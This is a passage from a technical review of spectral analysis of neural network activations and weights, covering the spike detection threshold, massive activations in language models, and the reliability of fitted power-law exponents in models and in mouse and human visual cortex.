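The ten signal directions described above have much higher variance than the noise. Weaker directions may not be visible in the sample spectrum, and the spiked covariance model describes when this happens. In the model's simplest form, the population covariance is σ²I + θuuᵀ, where the unit vector u is the spike and θ is its excess variance. The variance is σ² + θ along u and σ² in every direction orthogonal to u.

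In a finite sample, the Marchenko–Pastur law spreads the noise eigenvalues up to an edge at σ²(1 + √q)². The spike produces a separate eigenvalue above that edge only if

θ > σ²√q.

This is the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché threshold, named after the three mathematicians who established it in 2005.

The reason for the square root is that the largest sample eigenvector does not point exactly along u. It leans towards noise directions that happen to correlate with u in the sample, and this raises its variance. Let μⱼ be the sample eigenvalues of the noise in the other d − 1 dimensions. For large samples, the top eigenvalue λ solves

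λ = (σ² + θ) × (1 + (1/n) Σⱼ μⱼ / (λ − μⱼ)).

The factor σ² + θ is the variance along u, and the sum is the gain from chance correlations. This gain grows as λ approaches the noise eigenvalues from above and reaches √q at their upper edge. A solution above the edge therefore exists only if (σ² + θ)(1 + √q) is greater than σ²(1 + √q)². Dividing both sides by 1 + √q and subtracting σ² gives the threshold θ > σ²√q.

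Above the threshold, the sum equals qσ²/θ, so the position of the outlier is

λ = (σ² + θ)(1 + qσ²/θ).

A second formula gives the overlap between the sample eigenvector and u, which is the cosine of the angle between them, ignoring sign:

overlap² = (1 − qσ⁴/θ²) / (1 + qσ²/θ).

Below the threshold, the overlap tends to zero as the matrix grows. In *How Does Attention Help?*, Seddik (2026) credits the overlap formula to Paul (2007).

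The next table applies the formulas to a spike of θ = 3σ² in 4,096 dimensions, with σ² = 1. The true variance along u is 4 in every row.

| Inputs (n) | θ needed | Noise edge | Outlier | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.53 | 30.53 | none | 0 |
| 500 | 2.86 | 14.92 | 14.92 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 2.02 | 9.14 | 9.46 | 0.48 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.33 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.64 | 2.69 | 4.55 | 0.92 |

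With 1,000 inputs, the outlier is only 3% above the edge and more than twice the true variance. The estimated direction has an overlap of 0.48 with the true one, which corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees. A researcher who saw this eigenvalue would be right that a real direction exists but would estimate it poorly. If they removed the estimated direction from the model, or steered the model with it, they would mostly be acting on noise. With 500 inputs, the spike passes the threshold in theory, but it exceeds the edge by far less than the largest noise eigenvalue randomly fluctuates.

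The threshold can make gradual learning look sudden. Suppose θ grows steadily from 1 to 4 during training, and a researcher measures every checkpoint with 1,000 inputs. An outlier appears only once θ passes about 2, and then moves away from the edge. The apparent onset depends on the number of inputs. With 4,096 inputs, the outlier would appear as soon as θ passed 1, and with 200 it would never appear. When there are several spikes, each has to cross the threshold separately. *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks* (Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner, 2026) studies the reverse process in linear networks, where adding noise to the data drives the model through a sequence of such transitions.

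Dependence between rows makes weak directions harder to find. *Don't Learn the Shape* (2026), which applies the same threshold to time series forecasting, notes that autocorrelated noise can only raise the threshold. Tokens from the same text have a similar effect when their noise is correlated. The paper also cites a proof by Lelarge and Miolane that, with Gaussian noise, the information the data carry about a direction below the threshold vanishes in the limit, so a different analysis of the same unlabelled activations would not recover it. Labels can help. A researcher who knows which prompts are harmful can subtract the mean activation of the harmless ones from that of the harmful ones, and may find a direction that the eigenvalues do not show.

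Noise can hide a signal direction and inflate the dimension, but these are separate effects. In the earlier example with 25% noise, the effective rank rises from 10 to 55, yet all ten signal directions remain visible with 1,000 inputs because each has an excess variance of about 1,640σ². A spike at the detection threshold for 1,000 inputs holds only about 0.07% of the total variance.

### Misstated thresholds

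This theory has four similar expressions, each for a different quantity. The last column uses d = 4,096, n = 1,000 and σ² = 1.

| Quantity that must exceed the value | Value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Excess variance θ in the population | σ²√q | 2.02 |
| Population eigenvalue σ² + θ | σ²(1 + √q) | 3.02 |
| Strength of a spike added to a sample covariance of pure noise | σ²(q + √q) | 6.12 |
| Sample eigenvalue | σ²(1 + √q)² | 9.14 |

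*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that tracks the spectrum of a language model's activations as the model writes, in order to flag false or unfamiliar content. The paper defines θ as the excess variance but gives the condition as θ > σ²(1 + √q), which is the threshold for the population eigenvalue. It also calls this equivalent to the population eigenvalue exceeding σ²(1 + √q)², which is the edge for sample eigenvalues. The two conditions are not equivalent, and both are too strict. In the example, the first would require an excess of 3.02 and the second 8.14, when 2.02 is enough. Ettori's thesis summary, *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026), repeats the first condition.

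The mistake matters most when data are plentiful. At q = 0.01, the stated condition requires an excess of 1.1σ², eleven times the correct 0.1σ². The error is only about 9% for the 30-token windows in the thesis summary's results, where even a single layer with 4,096 dimensions gives q of about 137. The detector's reported accuracy can still be right, because the detector doesn't depend on the formula. It is trained on labelled examples to recognise which spectral features accompany false answers. But the mistake undermines the explanation of which directions count as signal.

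*Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (Loftus, 2026), which studies the weights of image classifiers, makes a subtler error by giving a threshold that doesn't match the spike it describes. The stated threshold, σ²√q, applies to a spike in the population covariance. But the paper describes the spike as a perturbation of a Wishart matrix, which is the sample covariance of Gaussian noise up to scaling. For a spike added after the noise is sampled, the threshold is larger, σ²(q + √q).

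Seddik's model shows how this larger value can arise in language data. Each token has a fixed embedding with a random component, and every text reuses the same V embeddings, so even infinitely many texts cannot average out the randomness. With δ = d/V, where d is the embedding dimension, the signal-to-noise ratio must exceed δ + √δ before the signal appears in the population covariance. For 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this minimum is about 0.21. With only 500 distinct tokens, it would be about 11. Having a finite number of texts adds a second threshold.

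Kim, Shin and Park (2026) state the condition correctly in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*. They study attention sinks, which are tokens, often the first in a text, that receive a disproportionate share of the model's attention. Their covariance matrix compares token positions and treats the feature dimensions as samples, so their aspect ratio is tokens divided by dimensions, the inverse of the usual one. They also warn that the threshold is only an idealised reference for a trained model, because the mechanism they study changes both the signal and the noise, and leaves the noise anisotropic.

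That warning applies to most activation matrices. Suppose that half of the noise dimensions have variance 0.5 and the other half 1.5, so the average is still 1. With d = 4,096 and n = 1,000, the noise edge moves from 9.14 to about 10.05. The outlier at 9.46 in the earlier example would then fall below the edge, and some eigenvalues of pure noise would lie above the 9.14 that the isotropic formula predicts. An eigenvalue above the isotropic edge therefore shows that the activations are not isotropic noise, but it may come from unequal noise variances rather than a distinct feature that the model has learned.

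The noise edge also depends on how σ² is estimated. Ettori's thesis summary describes a compression method that keeps only the directions above the noise edge and sets σ² from a quantile of the observed eigenvalues. Higher quantiles compressed the model more but eventually reduced its accuracy, and quantiles near the median worked best. The number of "signal" directions therefore depends partly on a setting tuned for compression.

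### Very few samples in very many dimensions

If a researcher samples ten prompts in 4,096 dimensions, q is about 410. Without centring, pure noise with σ² = 1 then gives ten nonzero eigenvalues between roughly 370 and 451. They are all far larger than the population variance of 1, and they are nearly equal because random vectors in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular. A spike needs an excess of only about 20 to pass the threshold, but the size of the observed eigenvalues does not show whether one exists.

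In *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, Xu (2026) argues that the threshold is uninformative in an even more extreme case. Xu studies weight changes instead of activations, using about ten successive updates to a model with around 10⁸ parameters. Xu estimates a detection threshold of 0.2 to 1.5 for the singular values, but the smallest observed values are 12 to 80. Xu concludes that every direction is signal and that the useful boundary is the largest gap between strong and weak signals.

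The threshold is indeed a poor guide here, but the comparison does not show that every direction is signal, because updates made only of noise would also pass. The observed singular values include noise, while the threshold is the strength a signal needs before noise is added. For W updates and p parameters, pure noise gives singular values about (p/(W − 1))^(1/4) times the threshold. With Xu's 10 updates and 160 million parameters, this factor is about 65, so thresholds of 0.2 to 1.5 imply noise singular values of roughly 13 to 97, which covers nearly all of the range Xu observed.

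Xu expects the threshold to matter again when there are many more updates, or when an analysis covers a single layer with around a thousand parameters. Activation studies usually fall in this more moderate range, with hundreds or thousands of inputs and a few thousand dimensions.

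## Can a few extreme activations decide the result?

The formulas for sampling bias and noise assume that all rows of the activation matrix have roughly the same norm. This assumption fails in most layers of a language model, where a few tokens have activations with norms hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. One such token can almost determine the value of a spectral measure by itself.

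"Heavy-tailed" can describe either the lengths of the rows or the eigenspectrum, and neither property implies the other. If activations are Gaussian and the i-th of 4,096 eigenvalues is proportional to 1/i, the spectrum has a long tail, but the rows' squared lengths are typically within about 20% of their average. If rows point in random directions, the population eigenvalues are all equal, even if the rows' lengths are very unequal. A slowly decaying spectrum makes an exponent hard to fit, while unequal lengths let a few rows outweigh all the others.

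### Where the extreme values come from

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They count an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in its layer. In one layer of Llama-2-7B, the largest magnitude was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. If the other values are roughly Gaussian, an ordinary token has a squared length of about 360 over the model's 4,096 dimensions. The largest value alone adds 6.9 million to its token's squared length, as much as the total for about 19,000 ordinary tokens.

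Massive activations appear in a few fixed dimensions (two in Llama-2-7B) and on a few kinds of token. Every language model in the study had them on the first token. Some also had them on the first period or newline, and others on commas and words such as "and" or "of".

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced how massive activations arise. One or two early blocks write huge values into the residual stream. Later blocks leave these values nearly unchanged until a few blocks near the end cancel them by writing similar values of the opposite sign. A token's position matters far more than its meaning. In seven models, more than 98% of vocabulary items produced massive activations when placed first. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention layer applies the same linear map to it in every text.

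Researchers disagree about the details of what triggers massive activations. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that an assumption in the earlier account held approximately in only one of six models. They trace massive activations to a single input dimension of one feed-forward layer. When they fed that layer random vectors, massive activations appeared if the largest value was in this dimension, but not if it was in either of the two other dimensions they show for comparison.

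The direction of these activations matters as much to the spectrum as their size. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that this direction barely changes between inputs or later layers. Massive tokens from different prompts therefore add their variance to the same eigenvalue.

### What one long row does to the spectrum

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved how strongly one long row affects the spectrum of a single text's uncentred activation matrix, which has one row per token. Let M be the squared length of the first token's row and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the other rows. Let α be the share of R that lies along the first row's direction.

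The largest squared singular value, σ₁², is the largest sum of squared projections that the rows have onto any one direction. Along the first token's own direction, that token contributes M and the others contribute αR. The best direction does at least as well, so

σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

Dividing by the total, M + R, gives a lower bound on the leading direction's share of the spectrum:

p = (M + αR) / (M + R).

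This also limits the entropy H. For a given leading share, the entropy is largest when the remaining share is spread evenly over the other r − 1 directions, where r is the rank of the matrix. Therefore

H ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1).

The last step requires p to be at least 1/r. The paper doesn't state this condition, but it always holds when the first token is massive. As M grows, p approaches 1, the bound approaches 0, and the effective rank approaches 1.

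Suppose 999 token activations have length 1 and are spread evenly over 300 directions, and one more activation is perpendicular to all of them. The table shows the effect of changing only the length of that one activation.

| Length of the one token | Participation ratio | Effective rank | Effective rank from singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 191 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 9.3 | 248 |
| 1 | 301 | 301 | 301 |

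Halving the length of the extreme activation raises the participation ratio by about 60% and quadruples the effective rank, although the other 999 tokens stay the same. The singular-value version changes much less but still rises by 30%.

Such a change in length can easily happen between training runs. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models, varying one setting at a time. Training on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 1,848, and removing weight decay (a penalty on large weights) raised it to 12,275. A researcher who compared the 100-billion-token and 200-billion-token models by participation ratio at a middle layer could report that the representations had expanded when much of the difference came from the first token.

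### Evidence from trained models

The theorem holds for any matrix, so its relevance depends on how large the first token's norm becomes in practice. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured six models on 7,500 school mathematics problems. The first token's norm rose by factors of 10³ to 10⁴ in the early layers, and the entropy dropped at the same layers. Across models, the correlation between layer-to-layer changes in norm and entropy averaged −0.9. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the entropy bound almost matched the measured entropy. In Gemma-7B, the same imbalance arose instead because the other tokens' norms shrank while the first token's stayed large.

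They then deleted the first feed-forward layer's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B, which is the source of the massive activation. The entropy stayed near 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. This shows that the massive activation causes the drop, but the size of the drop depends on the units. In bits, an entropy of 0.02 corresponds to an effective rank of 1.01, and 0.5 to only 1.4, which would still be extreme compression. The paper's plots label the same quantity "normalized entropy". If that means a fraction of the maximum, 0.5 corresponds to an effective rank of about 14 for a 200-token text.

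### Why more data may not help

Unequal row lengths also change the bias law for small samples, because the self-pairs behind its 1/n term grow with the fourth power of a row's length. For rows x₁, …, xₙ of unequal length, n is replaced by

n_eff = (Σ‖xᵢ‖²)² / Σ‖xᵢ‖⁴.

If all rows have the same length, n_eff equals n. In the example with one token of length 100, n_eff is 1.2. Without centring, the participation ratio can never exceed n_eff, because its denominator is the sum of squared dot products, and pairs of different rows can only increase that sum. The participation ratio in the example is therefore at most 1.2, whatever directions the 999 ordinary tokens point in.

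How n_eff grows depends on the distribution of row lengths. Suppose the probability that a row is longer than t falls as t to the power −a. If a is above 4, the average fourth power of the length is finite and n_eff eventually grows in proportion to n, though it may take many inputs to reach that rate. If a is between 2 and 4, the average fourth power keeps growing as inputs are added, because the sum is dominated by the longest rows. At a = 3, n_eff grows only as n to the power 2/3, so ten times as many inputs increase n_eff by a factor of about 4.6.

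Massive activations have a roughly fixed size, so their fourth powers have a finite average, but a sample may contain only a few of them. Suppose that a massive token occurs on average once per 1,000 rows, and that the other rows are those of the example. About 37% of 1,000-row samples then contain no massive token and give a participation ratio near 300, while the rest give about 1.2 or less. A larger sample makes the result stable, but the stable value mostly reflects the massive tokens, because they all share one direction and dominate the population covariance too.

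A bootstrap interval has the same problem. About 37% of resamples drawn with replacement from the example's 1,000 rows leave out the long row and give a ratio of about 230. The rest give 1.2 or less. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 1.1 to 230, and its width depends almost entirely on one row.

With extreme activations, the Marchenko–Pastur edge also stops separating signal from noise. A row of squared length L produces a sample eigenvalue of at least L/n, where n is the number of inputs, whatever the row's direction. With 4,096 dimensions, 1,000 inputs and a noise variance of 1, the edge is 9.14, so a row with a squared length above 9,140 pushes an eigenvalue over it. A typical row has a squared length of 4,096, so a row of pure noise needs to be only about 1.5 times as long as the others to look like a signal direction.

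### What each remedy discards

The simplest remedy is to drop the first token of every text. This loses little information, because that token's activation hardly depends on the text, but it misses periods, newlines and common words in models where those also have massive activations. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines models that mix standard attention with linear attention, which takes less compute. In these models, the token with the largest activation changes more often between adjacent layers than in models with standard attention alone, so a list of positions to drop may work at one layer and fail at the next. Dropping every row above a length cutoff catches these cases, but it can also remove unusual inputs that the researcher wants to study.

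Using only the last token of each prompt avoids the first token but not the delimiters. In Llama-2-7B, a one-sentence prompt ends on the first period in the text, which has a massive activation, while a two-sentence prompt ends on a period with an ordinary one. Averaging over all tokens is no safer, because the first token's contribution depends on the length of the prompt. A first-token activation with norm 100 contributes 5 to the average of a 20-token prompt and 1 to that of a 100-token prompt, so a leading direction of variation between prompts may mostly reflect prompt length.

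Centring doesn't help when one row in a thousand is massive, because subtracting the mean removes only a thousandth of that row's squared length. It works better when every row is a first token, but only if the activations are nearly constant. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the largest activation in Llama-2-7B had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141 across 100 sequences. After centring, this dimension would still have a variance of about 20,000, far more than the squared length of an ordinary token.

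*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) measured the effect of normalisation on Qwen3-0.6B, a 1,024-dimensional model, using about 31,000 tokens from 256 texts. At the middle layer, one direction held 99.5% of the variance even after centring, and the effective rank was 1.06. Rescaling every row to the same length raised the effective rank to 309, and the singular-value version rose from about 120 to 718. At the last layer, where the model's final normalisation had already evened out the lengths, rescaling changed the effective rank only from 192.9 to 192.2. Published measurements from the last layer are therefore much less exposed to extreme activations than those from the middle.

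Normalising rows discards all information about length, including real differences between inputs. It can also change the measured dimension even when there are no outliers. For two-dimensional Gaussian data with variances 4 and 1, it lowers the leading direction's share of the variance from 4/5 to 2/3 and raises the participation ratio from 1.47 to 1.8. This distortion shrinks when the variance is spread over many directions, because the rows then already have similar lengths.

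Centring can still change the result after the rows are normalised. Wang fine-tuned the model at 15 times the normal learning rate, which damaged it, and measured the singular-value rank of the last layer with normalised rows. The rank fell in all three runs when the data were centred, but rose in two of them when they were not.

Robust covariance estimators reduce the weight of long rows instead of removing them. Tyler's estimator, a standard choice, weights each row by the inverse of its squared length, measured relative to the estimated covariance. This avoids the distortion in the two-dimensional example, but in general the estimator needs more inputs than dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 prompts, it has no solution unless the researcher constrains the covariance, for example by pulling it towards equal variances. Like normalisation, it gives the shape of the spectrum but not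 the total variance.

### A stage of computation or a by-product?

The drop in entropy in the middle layers has two competing explanations. Skean and colleagues interpret it as an information bottleneck, in which the model discards irrelevant detail and keeps what is useful. They compared layers on 32 tasks that use activations as text embeddings, and some intermediate layer beat the last one in nearly every task, by 2% to 16% on average. They also found the entropy drop in an image model trained to predict the next patch, but not in image models trained in other ways. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also favour a functional explanation, with massive activations as the mechanism. In their account, early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers compress it, and late layers refine it for predicting the next token.

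A peak at the same depth as the compressed phase is weak evidence that compression helps. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues place that phase at roughly 20% to 85% of a model's depth, so almost any peak near the middle would fall inside it. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that representations separate cleanly by meaning, rather than by shared words, only in later layers, after the entropy has begun to rise.

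The other reading is that the low entropy is a by-product of one token's norm. Skean and colleagues found that most of the drop in entropy appears when a layer's output is added to the residual stream, which is where massive activations persist. Sun, Canziani and colleagues showed that models can work without these activations. Adding a second normalisation after each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved slightly from 10.1 to 9.8. Wang's figures also fit this reading. The middle layer had a far lower effective rank than the last layer before rescaling, but a higher one afterwards (309 against 192).

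Even so, massive activations have a function in existing models. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero in Llama-2-7B, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Fixing them at their mean values changed almost nothing. The model depends on them as constants, which carry no information about the input. The spike can therefore be necessary even though the low entropy it produces is not evidence of how the model compresses a text.

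Some compression may remain once all tokens have equal weight. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measured effective rank across layers for 19,880 prompt-model combinations. After each token was centred and normalised, the minimum still fell between the first and last measured layers in 91% of cases. This is weak evidence, because a minimum placed at random among 28 layers would fall between them 93% of the time. The average rise of 15.9 in effective rank from the minimum to the last layer is better evidence, because one token's norm cannot produce it after normalisation.

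## Can a fitted power-law exponent be trusted?

Researchers estimate the decay exponent α by fitting a straight line of slope −α to the spectrum on logarithmic axes, usually by least squares. Unlike the participation ratio, which is computed directly from the eigenvalues, α therefore depends on their fitting choices as well as on their sample.

### Ranks and weights

Real spectra rarely follow a power law across all ranks, so researchers choose a range of ranks to fit. *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2020) uses only the first ten components of a network's activations, because the spectrum drops sharply around the tenth. *Why all roads don't lead to Rome* (2025), a study of human visual cortex, uses ranks 10 to about 100 and weights each point by the inverse of the logarithm of its rank.

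The weights in the fit matter because high ranks crowd together on a logarithmic axis. Four fifths of the ranks from 1 to 500 lie in the last quarter of the axis, so an unweighted fit mostly describes the tail. Weighting each point by 1/rank gives every stretch of the axis roughly equal influence.

The table shows the effect on a spectrum with an exponent of 0.5 up to rank 10 and 1.2 beyond it. The eigenvalues are exact, with no noise or sampling error.

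| Ranks fitted | Weights | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | equal | 0.50 |
| 1–500 | 1/rank | 0.94 |
| 1–500 | equal | 1.15 |
| 11–500 | either | 1.20 |

The unweighted line through all 500 points has an R² of 0.99, even though the spectrum is not a single power law. Any smoothly falling curve looks nearly straight on log-log axes, so a high R² is weak evidence for a power law. *Why all roads don't lead to Rome* uses a high R² to decide where a power law holds.

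### How sampling bends a true power law

Sampling changes the slope even when the population spectrum is a perfect power law. With many inputs, the i-th sample eigenvalue is approximately

λᵢ × (1 + (1/n) Σⱼ λⱼ / (λᵢ − λⱼ)),

where the λs are population eigenvalues and the sum runs over every j except i. Smaller eigenvalues contribute positive terms and larger ones negative terms. The leading sample eigenvalues therefore come out too high. The expected total variance stays the same, so the tail comes out too low.

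The next table gives the error for a spectrum proportional to 1/i in 4,096 dimensions. The approximation above fails in the tail, so these values come from the full equation that Ledoit and Wolf use.

| Rank | 1,000 inputs | 4,096 inputs | 81,920 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +6% | +1% | 0% |
| 100 | +34% | +9% | 0% |
| 500 | +51% | +20% | +1% |
| 2,000 | eigenvalue is zero | −25% | 0% |
| 3,000 | eigenvalue is zero | −73% | −4% |

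A fitted exponent can be too low or too high, depending on which ranks the fit covers. Fits that stop well before the tail can be slightly too shallow. With 1,000 inputs, the slope between ranks 10 and 100 is 0.90 instead of 1, because the finite-sample error grows with rank. Fits that reach into the tail are too steep, often by a large margin. With 4,096 inputs, the slope between ranks 500 and 3,000 is 1.83.

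The direction of the error also depends on the true exponent. Kang and colleagues analyzed an infinite power law for a fixed set of inputs and a limited number of neurons, which has the same mathematics with rows and columns swapped. They found that the sample eigenvalues are too high if the true exponent is below 2 and too low if it is above 2.

*More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (2023) tested the direct method on 2,000 samples of synthetic data with a true exponent of 1.1, and found large finite-size effects. According to the paper, sample eigenvalues should be accurate only at ranks far below the number of samples. In the table's last column, where there are 20 inputs for each of the 4,096 dimensions, errors stay within 4% up to rank 3,000. Li and colleagues used 15,000 sequences, which would give a model of that size fewer than four per dimension.

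### The mouse visual cortex

The best-documented dispute over an exponent concerns mouse visual cortex. Stringer and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 neurons while showing mice each of about 2,800 natural images twice. They reported that the variance of the i-th component falls as 1/i.

Cross-validated principal component analysis (cvPCA) separates the response to an image from noise by using two sets of responses to the same images. It finds the principal directions from the first set, projects both sets onto each direction, and averages the product of the two projections over images. The noise in the two sets is independent, so it averages out of the product and leaves the variance that the images caused.

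Their theory explained why an exponent of 1 would be special. A population of neurons can carry more information if it spreads variance evenly over many directions. But if the spectrum is too flat, tiny changes in an image cause large changes in the response. A rough calculation shows where the limit lies. Suppose images vary along k dimensions, and describe the response as a sum of waves over that space. About f^k waves have a frequency below f, so the i-th wave has a frequency of about i^(1/k). A wave's squared rate of change grows with its squared frequency, so the response as a whole changes at a mean squared rate proportional to

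Σᵢ i^(−α) × i^(2/k).

This sum is finite only if α is greater than 1 + 2/k. For natural images k is very large, so the limit is close to 1. An exponent just above 1 would therefore mean that the cortex uses as many dimensions as it can while keeping its responses smooth.

Davidovich and Roudi (2022), in *Bayesian interpolation for power laws in neural data analysis*, questioned whether the data could show which side of that limit the exponent was on. Stringer and colleagues had fitted ranks 11 to 500, weighting each by 1/rank, and averaged the exponents of seven recordings. Davidovich and Roudi refitted each recording under three assumptions about the noise. For natural images, the exponent for the same recording could be above or below 1 depending on the assumption, and including all the ranks raised it. In synthetic data with a true exponent of 0.96, a wrong noise assumption could give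 an estimate above 1. The result was much more secure for simpler images that varied along eight dimensions, where every estimate exceeded the limit of 1.25 by about 15%.

These fits took the cvPCA eigenvalues as given. In *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Pospisil and Pillow (2024) showed that those eigenvalues are biased. cvPCA removes noise from the variance along each direction, but it takes the directions from noisy responses. With unlimited images, these directions converge to the eigenvectors of signal plus noise, which generally differ from those of the signal. cvPCA also cannot estimate more eigenvalues than there are images.

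Their alternative avoids estimating directions. For two images A and B, it takes the dot product of the first response to A and the second response to B, then multiplies it by the dot product of the first response to B and the second response to A. Each response is used only once and the noise is independent, so the expected product is the sum of the squared signal eigenvalues. Longer chains of images give the sums of higher powers of the eigenvalues. The method then fits the spectrum whose power sums best match these estimates, giving more weight to the reliable ones.

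Pospisil and Pillow tested cvPCA and the new method on simulated recordings with a known power law and the same noise as the real recordings. cvPCA gave exponents that were too low, especially when the noise directions were unrelated to the signal directions, while the new method recovered the true values. On the real data, a broken power law fitted better than a single one in all seven recordings. The exponent was about 0.5 for the first ten components and averaged 1.20 after that, compared with 1.01 from cvPCA. The choice of ranks cannot explain this gap, because Stringer and colleagues started their fit at rank 11, where accurate eigenvalues would already have followed the steeper part.

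The new spectrum is higher-dimensional than the 1/i spectrum by participation ratio, which is 1.68 times as large because the first ten components are more equal. It is lower-dimensional by the number of directions needed to reach 75% of the variance, about 357 compared with 902, because the remaining components fall faster.

In the reanalysis, the variance still spreads over hundreds of directions, and the tail exponent of 1.2 still satisfies the smoothness condition, which depends only on the tail. But the spectrum does not follow a single power law, and there is no longer evidence that the cortex sits exactly at the limit. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), the journal version of the reanalysis, keeps the broken power law. Some theories built on the old exponent can accommodate the change. *The cortical critical power law balances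 energy and information*, for example, replaced its single exponent with the two new ones and found the same qualitative behaviour.

Even if an exponent near 1 is confirmed, something other than smoothness could have produced it. Morales, Di Santo and Muñoz (2021), in *Quasi-universal scaling in mouse-brain neuronal activity...*, found power-law behaviour across the brains of resting mice. They attribute it to networks operating close to instability, where the connections between neurons produce a power-law tail.

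Evidence from other species varies in quality. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to 1 in macaques, but it uses cvPCA on only 166 neurons. In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025) analysed brain scans of people who each viewed about 10,000 images. They learned shared directions from repeated responses to some images, then measured the variance along those directions for other images. The human spectrum followed a single power law over nearly four orders of magnitude in rank, with an exponent of about 1.6.

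This does not overturn the mouse result. Gauthaman and colleagues warn that their exponent depends on the estimator and is not directly comparable with the mouse value. A scanner also measures blood flow in small volumes of tissue rather than the activity of single neurons. Gauthaman and colleagues found a spectrum with a similar slope, but about a tenth of the strength, in a frontal region outside the visual system, so the exponent may not reflect anything specific to vision.

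### Exponents of weight matrices

Exponents fitted to a language model's activations are subject to all these errors except the noise between repeated measurements, which is nearly absent. Other work fits exponents to the model's weights. This requires no inputs, so the number of prompts cannot bias the exponents, but the shape of each weight matrix can.

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney's theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation builds on their observation that the eigenvalues of WᵀW, where W is a well-trained weight matrix, often have a heavy tail. Their tool WeightWatcher fits the density of large eigenvalues as λ^(−α). This tail exponent α differs from the decay exponent, which describes how quickly the ranked eigenvalues fall, although papers use the same letter for both. If the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−s), the number of eigenvalues above λ is proportional to λ^(−1/s),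 so the tail exponent is 1 + 1/s. A steeper ranked spectrum therefore has a smaller tail exponent. For example, a decay exponent of 1/3 corresponds to a tail exponent of 4, and a decay exponent of 1 to a tail exponent of 2.

Many papers compute the tail exponent with the Hill estimator, which uses the k largest eigenvalues:

1 + k / Σᵢ ln(λᵢ / λₖ₊₁), with i from 1 to k.

The fitted exponent depends on k. In a typical trained network, Loftus got exponents from 1.47 to 1.87 by moving the cut-off from the 70th to the 95th percentile of the eigenvalues. Papers also disagree on which exponents are healthy. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) gives 2 to 4 as the well-regularised range. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) puts the upper limit, which depends on the matrix's shape, at 5 to 6.

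Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, studied how a weight matrix's shape affects the fitted exponent. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the scaled eigenvalues of a large square random matrix run from about 0 to 4, while those of a 512-by-100 matrix run only from about 0.31 to 2.08. A long, narrow layer therefore has a lighter tail and a larger exponent before any training, and can look undertrained when it is not. To correct for this, they cut every weight matrix into overlapping blocks of the same shape and fit the exponent to the blocks' pooled eigenvalues.

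One test used the corrected exponents to decide how many weights to remove from each layer of LLaMA-7B. With 80% of the weights removed, perplexity was 79.4, compared with 96.0 under the uncorrected method. However, the correction adds a new setting to tune, the block size. With 500-by-500 blocks, three of four runs gave perplexities between 95.9 and 99.2, which is no real improvement. Better pruning is also only indirect evidence that the corrected exponent measures how well a layer has trained.

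The tail exponent has a mixed record as a general measure of model quality. Loftus trained small image classifiers with varying shares of random labels, and the exponent of one layer predicted test accuracy with an R² of 0.984. Across 180 settings of width, depth, learning rate and weight decay with clean labels, the exponent's R² was 0.167, lower than the 0.219 for the overall size of the weights. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) compared language models with and without standard normalisation layers. In one comparison, 92.2% of layers in the model without normalisation had exponents in the power-law range, compared with 63.6% in the model with it. The model without normalisation nevertheless had a 27.9% worse validation loss.

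*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that data-free metrics can change when the network's function does not. A ReLU unit, for example, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten therefore leaves the network's output the same, but changes the eigenvalues of both weight matrices.

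### Testing a power law against alternatives

The standard alternative to the straight-line fit is the procedure Clauset, Shalizi and Newman set out in 2009. It estimates the exponent by maximum likelihood and chooses the start of the tail that minimises the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. It then checks the fit and uses likelihood ratios to compare the power law with alternatives such as an exponential or lognormal distribution. *Optimal Input Representation in Neural Systems at the Edge of Chaos* applies this procedure to the activity of simulated networks.

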